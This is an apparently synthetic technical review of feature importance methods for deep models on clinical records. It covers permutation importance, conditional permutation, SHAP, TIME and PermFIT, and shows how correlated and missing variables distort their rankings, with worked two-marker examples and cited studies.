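# Feature Importance for Deep Models on Clinical Records: Permutation, Learnable Dropout and Gradient Saliency Compared

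## What it means for a clinical variable to matter to a model

Feature importance techniques score each input of a predictive model by how much it matters. In medicine, the model is often a deep neural network, a program with many layers of fitted weights that takes in a patient's record and outputs the probability of an event such as death in hospital, organ failure within hours, or a disease within years. No single weight in the network represents creatinine or age, so nobody can tell which variables the network relies on by reading its weights. Importance scores are an attempt to identify those variables. Developers use them to look for errors, and researchers use them to look for risk factors. But a score is meaningful only under a stated definition of "matters", and the common definitions disagree most when variables are correlated, as clinical variables usually are.

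### What goes into the network

The simplest input is a static table, with one row per patient and one column per variable. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) analysed such a table for pneumonia, with 14,199 patients and 46 variables, including age, history of asthma, heart rate, blood tests and chest X-ray findings.

During a hospital stay, vital signs such as heart rate arrive every hour or so and laboratory results a few times a day, each with its own time stamp. Developers usually divide the stay into equal intervals and build a grid with one row per interval and one column per variable. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values* (Che, Purushotham and colleagues, 2018) uses two hospital datasets, one of which has 33 variables over roughly 48 hours. With hourly intervals, that makes 1,584 numbers per patient.

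Diagnoses enter the model as codes from a catalogue with thousands of entries. A network cannot do arithmetic on a code, so it stores an embedding for each one, a list of numbers (often a hundred or more) that training adjusts until codes with similar consequences have similar lists. An importance score for "diabetes" has to combine the scores of every number in its list, and the rule for combining them can affect how diabetes ranks against other variables.

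Most cells in an hourly grid are empty. In both hospital datasets that Che and colleagues used, more than 80% of the values were missing. Developers can fill a gap with the variable's average or the patient's last result, but then the network's input does not distinguish real measurements from filled-in ones. Developers therefore usually add a missingness indicator, an extra input for each variable and hour that equals 1 if someone took the measurement and 0 if not. Che and colleagues also supplied the time since the last measurement. If a laboratory measures lactate at hours 0 and 6, the indicator is 1 at those hours and 0 between them, while the time since the last measurement counts up from 1 to 6 and then starts again.

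Adding indicators and time gaps to a standard recurrent network helped modestly. The AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, rose from 0.825 to 0.838 on one dataset and from 0.816 to 0.823 on the other. These gains were no bigger than about one standard deviation across the test folds. A network that Che and colleagues designed around the missing values, which moves an old result towards the average as it ages, reached AUCs of 0.853 and 0.842.

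### Why the variables are correlated, and why a gap can predict

Much of the grid is redundant. Urea nitrogen and creatinine are waste products that the kidneys clear from the blood, so both rise when the kidneys fail. A patient's heart rate at 3 pm is a good guess at the heart rate at 4 pm, and where a developer has carried the last result forward, the two cells hold the same number. Missingness indicators also overlap. A doctor who asks for sodium often gets potassium and creatinine from the same tube of blood, so the indicators for those tests switch on and off together even when the results have little to do with each other.

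Gaps in a record are informative because doctors order tests for a reason. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) counted the days with laboratory results for 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients with life-threatening disease (class 4 on the ASA physical status scale) had about five times as many such days as healthy patients (class 1).

*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) is the largest demonstration, covering 669,452 patients of two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, whether the test was ordered was associated with survival three years later, regardless of the result. Ordering a test was usually associated with lower survival, but for 22 tests, such as those typical of routine check-ups, it was associated with higher survival. In a further comparison of 174 tests, the timing of the order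 predicted survival better than the result did for 118. For example, patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am had a survival rate of 85.4%, compared with 93.0% for patients with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% for those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Doctors rarely draw blood at 4 am from people who are well. Whether the patient was staying in the hospital explained only part of the link between hour and survival.

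Where a dataset has no missingness indicators, the values themselves can carry the same information. The pneumonia table records urea nitrogen as 0 when nobody measured it or when staff assumed it was normal, and the model that Caruana and colleagues fitted gave those patients a lower risk of death. Heart rate is 0 for 91% of patients, and the table contains no values between 40 and 120, so an importance score for heart rate largely measures whether somebody recorded an abnormal one. Adding indicators separates the effect of a variable's value from the effect of whether it was recorded, but splits the variable's importance across two inputs.

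### Three questions behind one score

People use importance scores to try to answer at least three questions. Does the trained model use the variable? Does the variable provide information about the outcome that the other variables don't? Would changing the variable change the outcome?

In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) make each question precise by defining what zero importance would mean for it. Here f is the trained model, Y is the outcome and Xⱼ is the variable being assessed.

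- The model does not use Xⱼ if some function g of the other variables gives the same output as f for every possible input. How common those inputs are among patients plays no part in this definition.
- Xⱼ adds no information if Y is independent of Xⱼ once the other variables are known. A closely related measure takes the lowest error that a class of models can reach without Xⱼ and subtracts the lowest error it can reach with Xⱼ.
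- Xⱼ has no causal effect if the distribution of Y stays the same whatever value someone sets Xⱼ to. Setting a value differs from observing it: ordering fewer tests at 4 am would not make anyone healthier.

Model reliance is how much a particular trained model uses a variable. It can easily differ from how much information the variable adds. Suppose two columns hold identical values and the model computes ½x₁ + ½x₂. The model uses both columns, yet each adds nothing once the other is known. A second model that computes x₂ alone makes the same prediction for every real patient without using x₁. Reliance is therefore a property of one model, while added information is a property of the data (or, in the version that compares errors, of the data and a class of models).

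A doctor choosing which blood tests to order cares about the information each one adds. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a doctor with several biomarkers who wants to know which of them are associated with a disease, and whether measuring a given one is necessary for the best prediction. A noisy copy of a useful marker is associated with the disease but isn't necessary for the best prediction. A variable can also have a causal effect without adding information. For example, a drug that improves survival only by lowering blood pressure adds nothing to a table that already holds the resulting blood pressure, even though withholding the drug would lead to more deaths.

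In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several kinds of model to predict death from pneumonia, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One system learned a readable rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. Logistic regression learned the same pattern, as did the additive model that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the data two decades later. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

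The models used asthma, and its weight was visible in the readable ones. Whether asthma added information depends on the other variables. It kept its negative weight alongside 45 of them, which suggests that it did. If the table also had a column for inhaler prescriptions that marked almost the same patients, asthma would add almost nothing, but a model that divided its weight between the two columns would still use it. Asthma's causal effect on death depends on the care patients receive. Without hospital treatment, asthma makes death from pneumonia much more likely, which is the reverse of what the models had learned. This is the case that matters when a doctor is deciding whom to send home.

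A high score for asthma would therefore have described the model accurately but been dangerous as a guide to admission. The rule stood out because it contradicted medical knowledge. A ranking is plausible when it agrees with such knowledge. The project's neural networks had no explicit rules to inspect. On one of its datasets they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers still judged them too risky to try on patients because nobody could tell what other patterns like the asthma rule they had learned.

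Hospital records alone rarely establish whether a variable causes an outcome. Raskutti and colleagues prove that association and causation coincide for a variable whose values are randomised, but asthma is not assigned at random, and withholding care to get cleaner training data would usually be unethical. Importance methods that only query a trained network cannot make up for the lack of randomisation.

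### One patient or all of them

A local score explains one patient's prediction, such as why the network put a woman's risk at 40%, while a global score covers a whole patient population. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) adds a second distinction, between explaining a model and explaining nature, and warns that scores suited to the model may not suit nature. An engineer looking for bugs wants a global account of the model, whereas someone ranking the genes that may influence a disease wants a global account of nature and may have no interest in the model. For epidemiological and clinical studies, *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (Chamma, Engemann and Thirion, 2023) argues for population-level scores that measure what a variable adds given the others.

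Researchers often build global scores by averaging local ones, and the result depends on how they average. In the Boston data, three-year survival was 94.3% for patients with a normal white blood cell count, 86.7% for those with a low count and 87.9% for those with a high one. A model that has learned this pattern will lower its risk estimate as the count rises towards the normal range and raise it as the count rises above that range. Averaging the signed effects lets the two directions cancel, which can make an informative test look useless. Averaging their absolute values avoids this problem but discards the direction. In time-stamped records, each variable has a local score for every hour, so researchers must also choose how to combine the 48 scores.

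### The methods in brief

Permutation importance shuffles one variable's values across patients and records how much the model's error rises. Learnable dropout randomly switches inputs on and off, and learns each input's probability of staying on while the model trains on the prediction task. Useful inputs should stay on more often, so inputs with higher keep probabilities rank higher. Gradient-based saliency takes the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input, either at the patient's own values or, in integrated gradients, averaged along a path from a reference input to those values.

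SHAP, which many studies use as a comparator, is a family of local scores based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among cooperating players. It treats the variables as players and the prediction as the payout, and credits each variable with its average contribution over all the sets of other variables it could join.

To compute those contributions, SHAP needs predictions with some variables absent, but an ordinary network needs a value for every input. The two main ways to fill in the absent variables correspond to the distinction between reliance and information. "Interventional" SHAP fills them in without regard to the known variables, so it measures how the prediction would change if someone forced a variable to a different value. "Conditional" SHAP fills them in with values that fit the known ones, so it measures how the expected prediction changes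 when a variable is observed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states that the two agree only when the variables are independent, and recounts the dispute over which to prefer. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional form for almost all purposes, because the conditional form treats association as causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional form for risk management, because the interventional form makes the model extrapolate to combinations of values that never occur.

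Both sides can be right. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between the conditional and interventional forms depends on purpose, and its experiment on gene-activity data shows that it also depends on the model. The conditional form recovered more of the truly relevant variables than the interventional form with a sparse regression, which tends to keep one of several correlated variables and drop the rest. The interventional form did better on a regression that spread weight among correlated variables than on the sparse one.

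### Datasets and a worked example

Five datasets recur in tests of these methods:

- PhysioNet 2012 is a public challenge dataset of intensive care stays, each covering about 48 hours, with death in hospital as the main outcome.
- MIMIC holds records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston; its third version, MIMIC-III, covers more than 58,000 admissions between 2001 and 2012.
- HiRID holds some 34,000 intensive care admissions to Bern University Hospital in Switzerland, with many bedside measurements every two minutes.
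- SUPPORT2 is a static table of about 9,100 seriously ill patients from five American hospitals, with their survival times.
- UK Biobank follows about 500,000 British volunteers, aged 40 to 69 when they joined, through questionnaires, blood samples and linked health records.

On real records nobody knows the correct ranking, so a small artificial case is useful alongside them. Take two blood markers, urea nitrogen x₁ and creatinine x₂, and rescale each to have mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is 0.9. The outcome, which could be a score for the severity of illness, is

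y = x₁ + x₂ + ε,

where ε is random noise with mean 0, independent of both markers. The model's error is the average squared difference between its prediction and y. The best linear model has weights (1, 1), so it predicts x₁ + x₂. The two markers enter the outcome, the data and this model in exactly the same way, which leaves no ground for ranking one above the other.

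## Permutation importance and its variants for patient records

To compute the permutation importance of creatinine, a developer shuffles its values across patients. The column keeps its average and spread, but the values no longer match the patients, so they carry no information about who will die. If the predictions get hardly any worse, the model made little use of creatinine. The network does not change, so the score measures how much the model relies on creatinine.

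### The procedure

Calculating permutation importance requires a trained model, a table of patients with known outcomes, and a loss, which is the penalty for a single prediction. Squared error is a common loss for numeric outcomes. For yes-or-no outcomes, developers often use log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

1. Run the model on the unaltered table and compute the average loss.
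2. Shuffle the column for one variable across patients, leaving all other columns and the outcomes in place.
3. Run the model on the altered table and compute the average loss again.
4. Subtract the original loss from the new one.
5. Restore the column, repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh shuffles, and average the differences.

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the data. His version computes each patient's loss using only the trees trained without that patient (Hooker and Mentch, 2019, *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*).

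Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extended permutation importance to any prediction model and called it model reliance. It is the expected loss when the variable comes from one patient and everything else, including the outcome, comes from another, divided by the ordinary expected loss. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling the variable doubles the loss. The ratio can fall below 1, such as when a model treats a harmful variable as protective. To estimate the scrambled loss, they average over every possible pairing of two different patients, so the result doesn't depend on one random shuffle. With 10,000 patients this takes about 100 million predictions per variable, so they also offer a faster version that splits the patients into two halves and exchanges the variable between them.

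### The result for linear models

For a linear model fitted by least squares, the score has a simple formula. Hooker and Mentch state it as a sum over patients. Dividing by the number of patients gives

importance of xⱼ = 2 βⱼ² Var(xⱼ),

where βⱼ is the variable's weight and Var(xⱼ) its variance.

In the two-marker example, the model predicts x₁ + x₂, so its error for each patient is the noise ε. Shuffling replaces a patient's x₁ with another patient's value, x₁′, and the error becomes ε − (x₁′ − x₁). The average squared error is then the original loss plus the average of (x₁′ − x₁)², because the noise is unrelated to either value and the cross term averages to zero. Since x₁ and x₁′ are independent draws from a distribution with variance 1, their average squared difference is 1 + 1 = 2, which is the importance of x₁. The same calculation gives 2 for x₂. Fisher and colleagues' ratio also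 depends on the noise, and is 3 for both markers if ε has variance 1 and 1.5 if ε has variance 4. For a given model and dataset, the ratio and the difference rank variables in the same order.

This calculation does not use the correlation of 0.9, but the correlation matters a great deal if the developer deletes x₁ and retrains. The best model then predicts 1.9x₂, and its squared error is only 0.19 higher than before, because creatinine provides most of the information lost with urea nitrogen. Fisher and colleagues call this second measure algorithm reliance, since it compares two models and does not describe how much either one relies on the variable.

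Neural networks do not necessarily follow the linear formula. Shuffling a feature's values across patients creates some records with high urea nitrogen and low creatinine. This combination is rare in the training data, so a network's output for those records may be erratic.

### Choices that change the ranking

Developers can compute the score on the training patients or on held-out ones. If a network has memorised chance patterns in a variable, shuffling that variable will raise the loss on the training patients but not on new ones. Variables that are important only on the training data may be causing the model to overfit, according to the user guide for the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn (Debian's *permutation_importance.rst*). Fisher and colleagues prove that training data can give good estimates when the class of models is simple enough for the number of patients. A large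 network trained on a few thousand patients may well not meet that condition, so held-out data are the safer choice.

The choice of loss matters most when the outcome is rare. Suppose a patient who died had a predicted risk of 20%, and shuffling lactate cuts it to 2%. The patient's log loss rises from 1.6 to 3.9. Accuracy with a cut-off of 50% does not change, because both predictions count as "will survive". The AUC falls only to the extent that the patient now ranks below survivors who previously ranked lower. If 2% of patients die, a model that predicts survival for everyone is 98% accurate, so accuracy can miss most of what a useful variable contributes. Log loss can instead be too sensitive, because a few confident mistakes can dominate the average.

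The number of shuffles varies. The Alibi library makes 50 by default, according to Seldon's *permutation importance*, while *AI-driven integration of imaging and radiology language improves stroke mortality prediction* uses 30 and records the fall in AUC on test patients. More shuffles reduce the randomness from shuffling, but they don't reduce the uncertainty from having a limited number of patients or show how much retraining the network would change the scores.

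Studies that use missingness indicators must also choose whether to shuffle each test's value and indicator separately or together. Suppose a patient's doctor never ordered lactate, so the indicator is 0 and the value column holds the population average. Shuffling only the values can give this patient a lactate of 8 while the indicator still marks it as unmeasured, a combination that never occurs in the training data. Shuffling only the indicator can mark the population average as a real measurement. Shuffling the two together keeps them consistent and measures how much the model relies on the test as a whole, including the doctor's decision to order it. A test whose importance is split between the two inputs can rank low on each but high when they are shuffled together, so studies that shuffle them separately are not comparable with studies that shuffle them together.

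### Two procedures with the same name

Some software uses "feature permutation" for a different quantity. In Captum, a library for explaining neural networks built in PyTorch, *Feature Permutation* shuffles a variable within a batch of patients and returns the difference between the model's outputs before and after shuffling. This calculation does not use the patients' actual outcomes, and it can give a separate number for each patient.

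In the two-marker example, a patient with x₁ = 2 whose value is shuffled to −1 gets a score of 3, because the output falls by 3. The score varies between shuffles, and its average over many shuffles is 2, the distance between the patient's marker and the population mean. A patient with an average marker value gets an average score near 0, however heavily the model relies on the marker. For a linear model, the signed scores in a batch add up to zero, so a global ranking has to average absolute or squared changes instead.

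Even then, the output-based ranking can differ from the loss-based one. Suppose an overfitted model predicts x₁ + x₂ + ½x₃, where x₃ has variance 1 and is unrelated to everything else. Shuffling x₃ changes the output by an average squared amount of 0.5, so the output-based method gives it some importance. The loss-based score is 0 because the loss on new patients stays the same on average, as the shuffled x₃ is just as unrelated to the outcome as the original. The output-based score can therefore help a developer looking for bugs find a variable that the model uses without improving its predictions.

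Captum's documentation describes permutation importance as a change in output, but its pseudocode computes a change in error. The pseudocode also subtracts the shuffled error from the original error, which makes the scores of useful variables negative. A reply in the forum thread *How can I use a permutation-based importance feature using captum* recommends getting the loss-based score by passing the library a function that returns the model's score on the batch instead of its predictions. Captum requires more than one patient per batch, and in a small batch each patient's scores depend heavily on which other patients are in it.

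### Which hours matter, and in what order

A 48-hour stay with 76 inputs per hour has 3,648 cells. Shuffling one cell at a time tends to reveal little, because the network can get almost the same value, such as a heart rate, from the hour before. *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models* (Sood and Craven, 2022) introduces TIME, a method that shuffles whole stretches of a variable's history.

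TIME starts by exchanging a variable's entire series between patients and testing whether the loss rises. If it does, TIME looks for the window of hours responsible. It searches for the longest stretch at the start of the stay that accounts for less than (1 − γ)/2 of the whole series' importance, then for the longest such stretch at the end, and keeps the hours between them as the important window. The user chooses γ; with γ = 0.9, the limit is 5% at each end. Finally, TIME shuffles the hours inside the window separately for each patient. This keeps the patient's values but destroys their order, so a rise in loss suggests that the model responds to trends.

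At each step, TIME computes a p-value by adding one to the number of shuffles with a loss no higher than the original, then dividing by the total number of shuffles plus one. Testing dozens of variables will produce some small p-values by chance, so TIME controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. It tests a variable's window only if the variable itself passed, and tests the order only if the window passed.

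The number of shuffles limits what such a procedure can find. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. At a false discovery rate of 10% across 76 variables, the standard correction accepts a p-value of that size only if at least four variables reach it. Across 3,648 separate cells, at least 182 cells would have to reach it. This probably explains why the cell-by-cell method with the same correction, which Sood and Craven ran for comparison, found no important inputs on hospital data.

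On artificial data where the relevant variables were known, TIME found 93% of them, and 3.7% of the variables it reported were false positives. Ordinary cell-by-cell permutation found 84%, with 16% false positives, even though Sood and Craven gave it the number of relevant inputs. The artificial models suited TIME because each relevant variable mattered in exactly one continuous window, as TIME assumes.

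The hospital experiment used MIMIC-III to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of a stay. The model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that processes a stay hour by hour. It was trained on 14,682 stays, and 13.2% of patients in the dataset died. Some of its 76 inputs indicated which values had been filled in. Sood and Craven analysed the network on 3,221 validation stays, with 200 shuffles, γ = 0.9 and a false discovery rate of 10%. TIME kept 31 inputs. The windows for these inputs lay almost entirely in the later part of the 48 hours, and the order of values mattered for some of the inputs.

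To check the selection, Sood and Craven removed the other 45 inputs, set the hours outside each window to zero, and retrained the network. They did the same with the inputs chosen by other methods, allowing each method the same number of inputs and hours.

| Inputs used for retraining | AUC on test stays | Separate windows |
|---|---|---|
| All 76, full history | 0.838 | – |
| Chosen by TIME | 0.835 | 31 |
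| Chosen by cell-by-cell permutation | 0.837 | 225 |
| Chosen at random (20 trials) | 0.801 ± 0.015 | 31 |

Both TIME's selection and that of cell-by-cell permutation lost almost no predictive performance. TIME's advantage is that a clinician can look through its 31 windows more easily than 225 fragments. Random selections also did fairly well, which fits the redundancy of hospital records. The test shows that the chosen inputs hold most of the predictive information. Because the network could learn new weights, the test is weaker evidence that the original network relied on those inputs rather than on close substitutes.

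TIME needs regularly spaced series of equal length, and it reports a single window even when a model uses several separate ones. Sood and Craven also warn that shuffling can create unrealistic records and inflate the scores of correlated variables. Their software can shuffle a group of variables together, which would suit a laboratory value and its indicator.

### PermFIT: a significance test for deep networks

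*Permutation-based identification of important biomarkers for complex diseases via machine learning models* (Mi, Zou and colleagues, 2021) introduces PermFIT, a test of whether a candidate biomarker's importance score is larger than chance would produce. It works with deep networks, random forests and support vector machines.

PermFIT divides the patients into several groups, often five. It trains a model on all the groups but one, then shuffles a variable among the patients left out and records how much each patient's loss (log loss for yes-or-no outcomes) rises. Repeating this for every group gives one number per patient, and the average of these numbers is the variable's importance score. Dividing the score by its standard error (the standard deviation of the numbers over the square root of the number of patients) gives a test statistic, and a one-sided comparison with the normal distribution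 gives the p-value. Keeping the training and scoring patients apart is essential, because an overfitted network would otherwise appear to rely on useless variables. The model needs no retraining for each variable, so testing 100 variables takes little more computation than testing one.

Mi and colleagues tested PermFIT on artificial data with 1,000 patients and 100 variables in ten blocks of ten. Five variables, each in a different block, affected the outcome. When the variables were independent, PermFIT with a deep network flagged 5.4% of the irrelevant variables in those five blocks, about what a valid test should flag at the 5% significance level. When variables within a block had a correlation of 0.8, it flagged 18.8% of them, and the standard random forest measure flagged 88.3%. Increasing the sample to 5,000 patients did not lower PermFIT's rate, which was 20.7%.

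These errors concern which variables matter for the outcome. A network trained on 1,000 patients will often give some weight to a useless variable that is closely correlated with a useful one, and shuffling that variable makes the network's predictions worse. PermFIT may therefore be describing the fitted network correctly when it flags the variable. But Mi and colleagues present the test as a way of finding biomarkers, and for that purpose a false alarm rate of nearly one in five is a serious problem.

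PermFIT was also applied to data from 366 people with kidney cancer, using 118 protein measurements to predict who would survive five years. A support vector machine restricted to the proteins that PermFIT selected was right 74.4% of the time, compared with 69% using all the proteins. The deep network reached 75.1% after selection. Six of the proteins were highly correlated with one another. The standard random forest measure selected five of those six, while PermFIT selected none with any of its three kinds of model. Nobody knows which selection is right, although the better predictions are evidence for PermFIT's.

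Networks train poorly when variables greatly outnumber patients, and PermFIT has the same weakness. Zou, Xenakis and colleagues (2025), in *A deep learning feature importance test framework for integrating informative high-dimensional biomarkers*, added a screening step and named the result HdFIT. The screening step fits a separate linear regression for each biomarker, adjusting for clinical variables, and keeps a preset number with the strongest associations. PermFIT then tests the remaining biomarkers together with the clinical variables. In a simulation with 1,000 variables, 500 patients and nonlinear effects, screening cut the final network's squared prediction error from 35.7 to 20.7. With 10,000 variables, the network could not run without screening.

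Zou and colleagues' real dataset had 288 young children, nine behavioural and demographic variables such as age and sugary snacks, and the abundance of 417 microbial species in the mouth. The outcome was the amount of tooth decay. PermFIT alone selected 43 variables, and a network using them made predictions that correlated at 0.547 with the true values. HdFIT screened the species down to 100 and selected 19 variables, only ten of which PermFIT alone had also selected, and the correlation rose to 0.637. But the test set held only 25 children, which gives the correlation of 0.637 a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.32 to 0.82, so the improvement could easily be chance.

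Screening with a straight-line regression can discard a biomarker whose high and low values are both dangerous, like the white blood cell count in the Boston data, before the network can use it. Zou and colleagues suggest adding quadratic terms to the regression, which would catch that pattern if the developer thinks to include them.

### Permutation and SHAP on Dutch primary-care records

Permutation and SHAP rankings can differ even for a simple model. Markus, Fridgeirsson and colleagues compared the two in *Explaining patient-level prediction models using permutation feature importance and SHAP*, using records from Dutch general practices. The dataset covered 289,082 patients aged 60 or over, of whom 5,623 (1.9%) died within 90 days of a visit. The model had 50 variables and an AUC of 0.78. Because it was a logistic regression, its coefficients provided a third ranking.

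The top-five lists by permutation, SHAP and coefficient contained nine different variables in total. Only two, a recent corneal infection and a recent vascular disorder of the pelvis, appeared in all three lists. Temozolomide, a chemotherapy drug, ranked 4th by permutation, 11th by SHAP and 13th by coefficient. Goserelin, a hormone treatment for cancer, ranked 27th by permutation, 4th by SHAP and 45th by coefficient.

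The model is too simple for hidden interactions to explain the disagreement, much of which follows from the definitions. Permutation importance, unlike a coefficient, depends on how many patients have a condition. In the linear formula, a yes-or-no variable that applies to a fraction p of patients has variance p(1 − p). A diagnosis with weight 3 that affects one patient in 1,000 would therefore score about 0.018, while one with weight 0.5 that affects 30% would score 0.105, reversing their order by coefficient. The formula is only a guide here, because Markus and colleagues measured permutation importance by accuracy. With so few deaths, that choice may have made the permutation ranking depend on a small number of patients. They also computed SHAP on a random sample of 1,000 patients to save time, and a diagnosis found in one patient per 1,000 would appear in it about once.

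Importance methods agree more closely on other datasets. *Leveraging Machine Learning to Assess Post-COVID-19 Glycemic Control in Diabetic Patients* reports very similar results from permutation and SHAP, with body mass index, earlier insulin use and zip code at the top of the permutation ranking. *Understanding the Size of the Feature Importance Disagreement Problem in Real-World Data* (Markus, Fridgeirsson and colleagues, 2023) investigated what causes the disagreement by altering the complexity of two Dutch and two public datasets and measuring how much the rankings diverged.

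Several explanation methods also become too slow when health records contain thousands of codes. Markus, Kors and colleagues (2024) report this problem in *Trade-offs in the design of explainable prediction models for health care*. They conclude that a model people can read directly may be preferable to a complex one explained afterwards, because the explanations may not describe the model accurately. They also found that readable models usually predict somewhat less well, by an amount that varies between tasks.

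## Permutation importance when clinical variables are correlated

Correlation can make a permutation score too high or too low. The score is too high when shuffling creates patients unlike any in the training data and the model's erratic output for them raises the loss. It is too low when other variables supply much of the information that shuffling destroyed, so each variable in a useful group can rank low. Both errors can occur in the same ranking, and readers can't tell from the scores alone which variables are affected.

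### Scores from impossible patients

If the markers in the two-marker example are normally distributed, they differ by more than 1.34 in about one in 370 real patients. After one marker is shuffled, they differ by that much in about a third of patients, and the model has to extrapolate for that third. Hooker and Mentch give a starker example, in which a model's inputs include sex and pregnancy, and shuffling pregnancy creates records of pregnant men.

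Their main evidence is a simulation with ten variables, each ranging evenly from 0 to 1. The outcome is

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + ε,

where the noise ε is very small. Only x₁ and x₂ are ever correlated, at 0 in one version and 0.9 in the other. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear regression on 2,000 observations, and averaged the rankings over repeated simulations. The first five variables have the same weight and the same spread, so they should tie.

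At a correlation of 0, all three models produced the right order, including the tie. At 0.9, the linear regression still did, but the forest and the network ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and often above x₉, which has a larger weight. Inflating the importance of x₁ and x₂ therefore required both correlated variables and a flexible model. When Hooker and Mentch lowered the weights of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8, weak correlations stopped distorting the ranking in larger samples, and the distortion from strong correlations shrank as the sample grew.

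To see what goes wrong, they simplified the outcome to x₁ plus noise, so that x₂ was useless, and kept the correlation near 0.9. No observation combines a high x₁ with a low x₂, but shuffling x₂ creates such cases. Each tree in the forest predicts such a case by averaging the outcomes of the observations its splits group with it. Some trees use observations where both variables are high, and others use observations where both are low. Changing x₂ therefore changes the forest's prediction, and x₂ gets a positive score. Neural networks had a different problem. A hundred networks trained on such data agreed where there were observations but diverged widely elsewhere, and this variation adds to the loss after shuffling.

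Extrapolation explains only part of the inflation. Hooker and Mentch note that two correlated variables with equal effects form a strong joint signal, so a forest splits on them more often and fits their effects more closely than those of x₃, x₄ and x₅.

### Information that other variables replace

In the two-marker example, shuffling urea nitrogen alone raises the loss by 2, and so does shuffling creatinine alone. Shuffling them together, so that each patient receives both values from the same other patient, raises it by 7.6. The model predicts the sum x₁ + x₂, which has variance 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8, and the average squared difference between two patients' sums is twice that. The two separate increases add up to 4, and the remaining 3.6 comes from the correlation between the markers.

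If the weights have opposite signs, the individual scores instead add up to more than the joint score. Suppose a model relies on pulse pressure, which is systolic minus diastolic blood pressure, and the two pressures each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Shuffling either pressure alone still raises the loss by 2, but shuffling them together raises it by only 0.4, because pulse pressure varies little between patients.

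Dilution is much worse when a model spreads its weight over many near-copies. If ten columns hold the same values and the model gives each a weight of 0.1, shuffling one column raises the loss by 0.02, while shuffling all ten together raises it by 2.

Prakash, Jelinek and Atef (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware fourier-encoded attentive Bi-GRU for non-invasive blood glucose estimation*, trained a network to estimate glucose from an optical pulse signal and skin conductance, recorded at the wrists of ten adults with type 1 diabetes. Each 32-second window contains 1,600 values of each signal. The average error on test records was 3.09 mg/dL, and shuffling the most important single value raised it by only about 0.063 mg/dL. Prakash and colleagues attribute the small scores to the correlation between neighbouring values, and recommend looking at the ranking and the contrast between the two signals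 instead of the size of the scores.

By that comparison, the pulse signal looks about ten times as important as skin conductance, whose top value scored only 0.0065. But dilution may have distorted it too. The wristband measures skin conductance 4 times a second, and the researchers upsampled it to 50 values a second, so each value has closer substitutes than a value of the pulse signal, which the wristband measures 64 times a second. Shuffling each signal as a whole would give a fairer comparison.

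Hüppi, Langer and Vieira (2026), in *Quantifying generalization error in machine learning prediction of cognitive decline*, suspect that dilution affected one of their rankings. Their random forest predicted how quickly people's scores would worsen on a dementia rating (CDR-SOB) and a short cognitive test (MMSE). In a cohort of 1,237 people, the starting CDR-SOB score was not among the 15 most important variables, even though the forest was predicting change in that score. The starting CDR-SOB and MMSE scores had a correlation of −0.72. In their other cohort, the correlation was nearly as strong (−0.64), but the starting CDR-SOB score was in the top 15, so dilution is probably not the whole explanation.

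Some researchers choose permutation importance in the mistaken belief that correlation does not affect it. *AI-driven integration of imaging and radiology language improves stroke mortality prediction* calls the method "robust to multicollinearity" and says it isolates each variable's "unique predictive signal". That study uses a logistic regression, which is less prone to erratic extrapolation than a forest or a network. Dilution can still affect it, because its inputs include the probabilities that a radiology report describes brain swelling and midline shift, and swelling is a common cause of midline shift. The score also does not isolate a unique signal, since each marker in the two-marker example scores 2 even though creatinine can replace most of what urea nitrogen contributes.

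### Shuffling only what the other variables cannot predict

Conditional permutation importance avoids most impossible patients by leaving the predictable part of a variable alone. For creatinine, the steps are:

1. Train a second model to predict creatinine from all the other inputs.
2. Subtract each patient's predicted creatinine from the real value, which leaves a residual.
3. Shuffle the residuals across patients, and add each one to its new patient's predicted creatinine.
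4. Run the original network on the altered table and record the rise in loss.

A patient with failing kidneys usually gets another high creatinine value this way, instead of a healthy person's.

In the two-marker example, the best prediction of x₁ from x₂ is 0.9x₂, and the residual has variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The average squared difference between two patients' residuals is 2 × 0.19 = 0.38. Each marker therefore scores 0.38, less than a fifth of its ordinary score.

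Removing a marker and retraining increases the error by only half as much, 0.19, because the retrained model just lacks the residual. Conditional permutation replaces the patient's residual with another patient's, which adds a second error of the same size. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) includes a factor of ½ in its definition of the conditional score, which makes the two measures agree in this example.

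Hooker and Mentch tried both measures on their ten-variable simulation, along with two hybrids that shuffle a variable and then retrain. All four ranked the variables in the same order for the forest, the network and the linear regression, apart from random variation. They also gave x₁ and x₂ lower scores when the two were correlated, whereas ordinary permutation had given them higher scores.

Retraining requires a new network for each variable, and the resulting score does not describe any single network. Conditional permutation keeps the original network and requires only a smaller model for each variable. It measures how much that network relies on the part of the variable that the other variables cannot predict.

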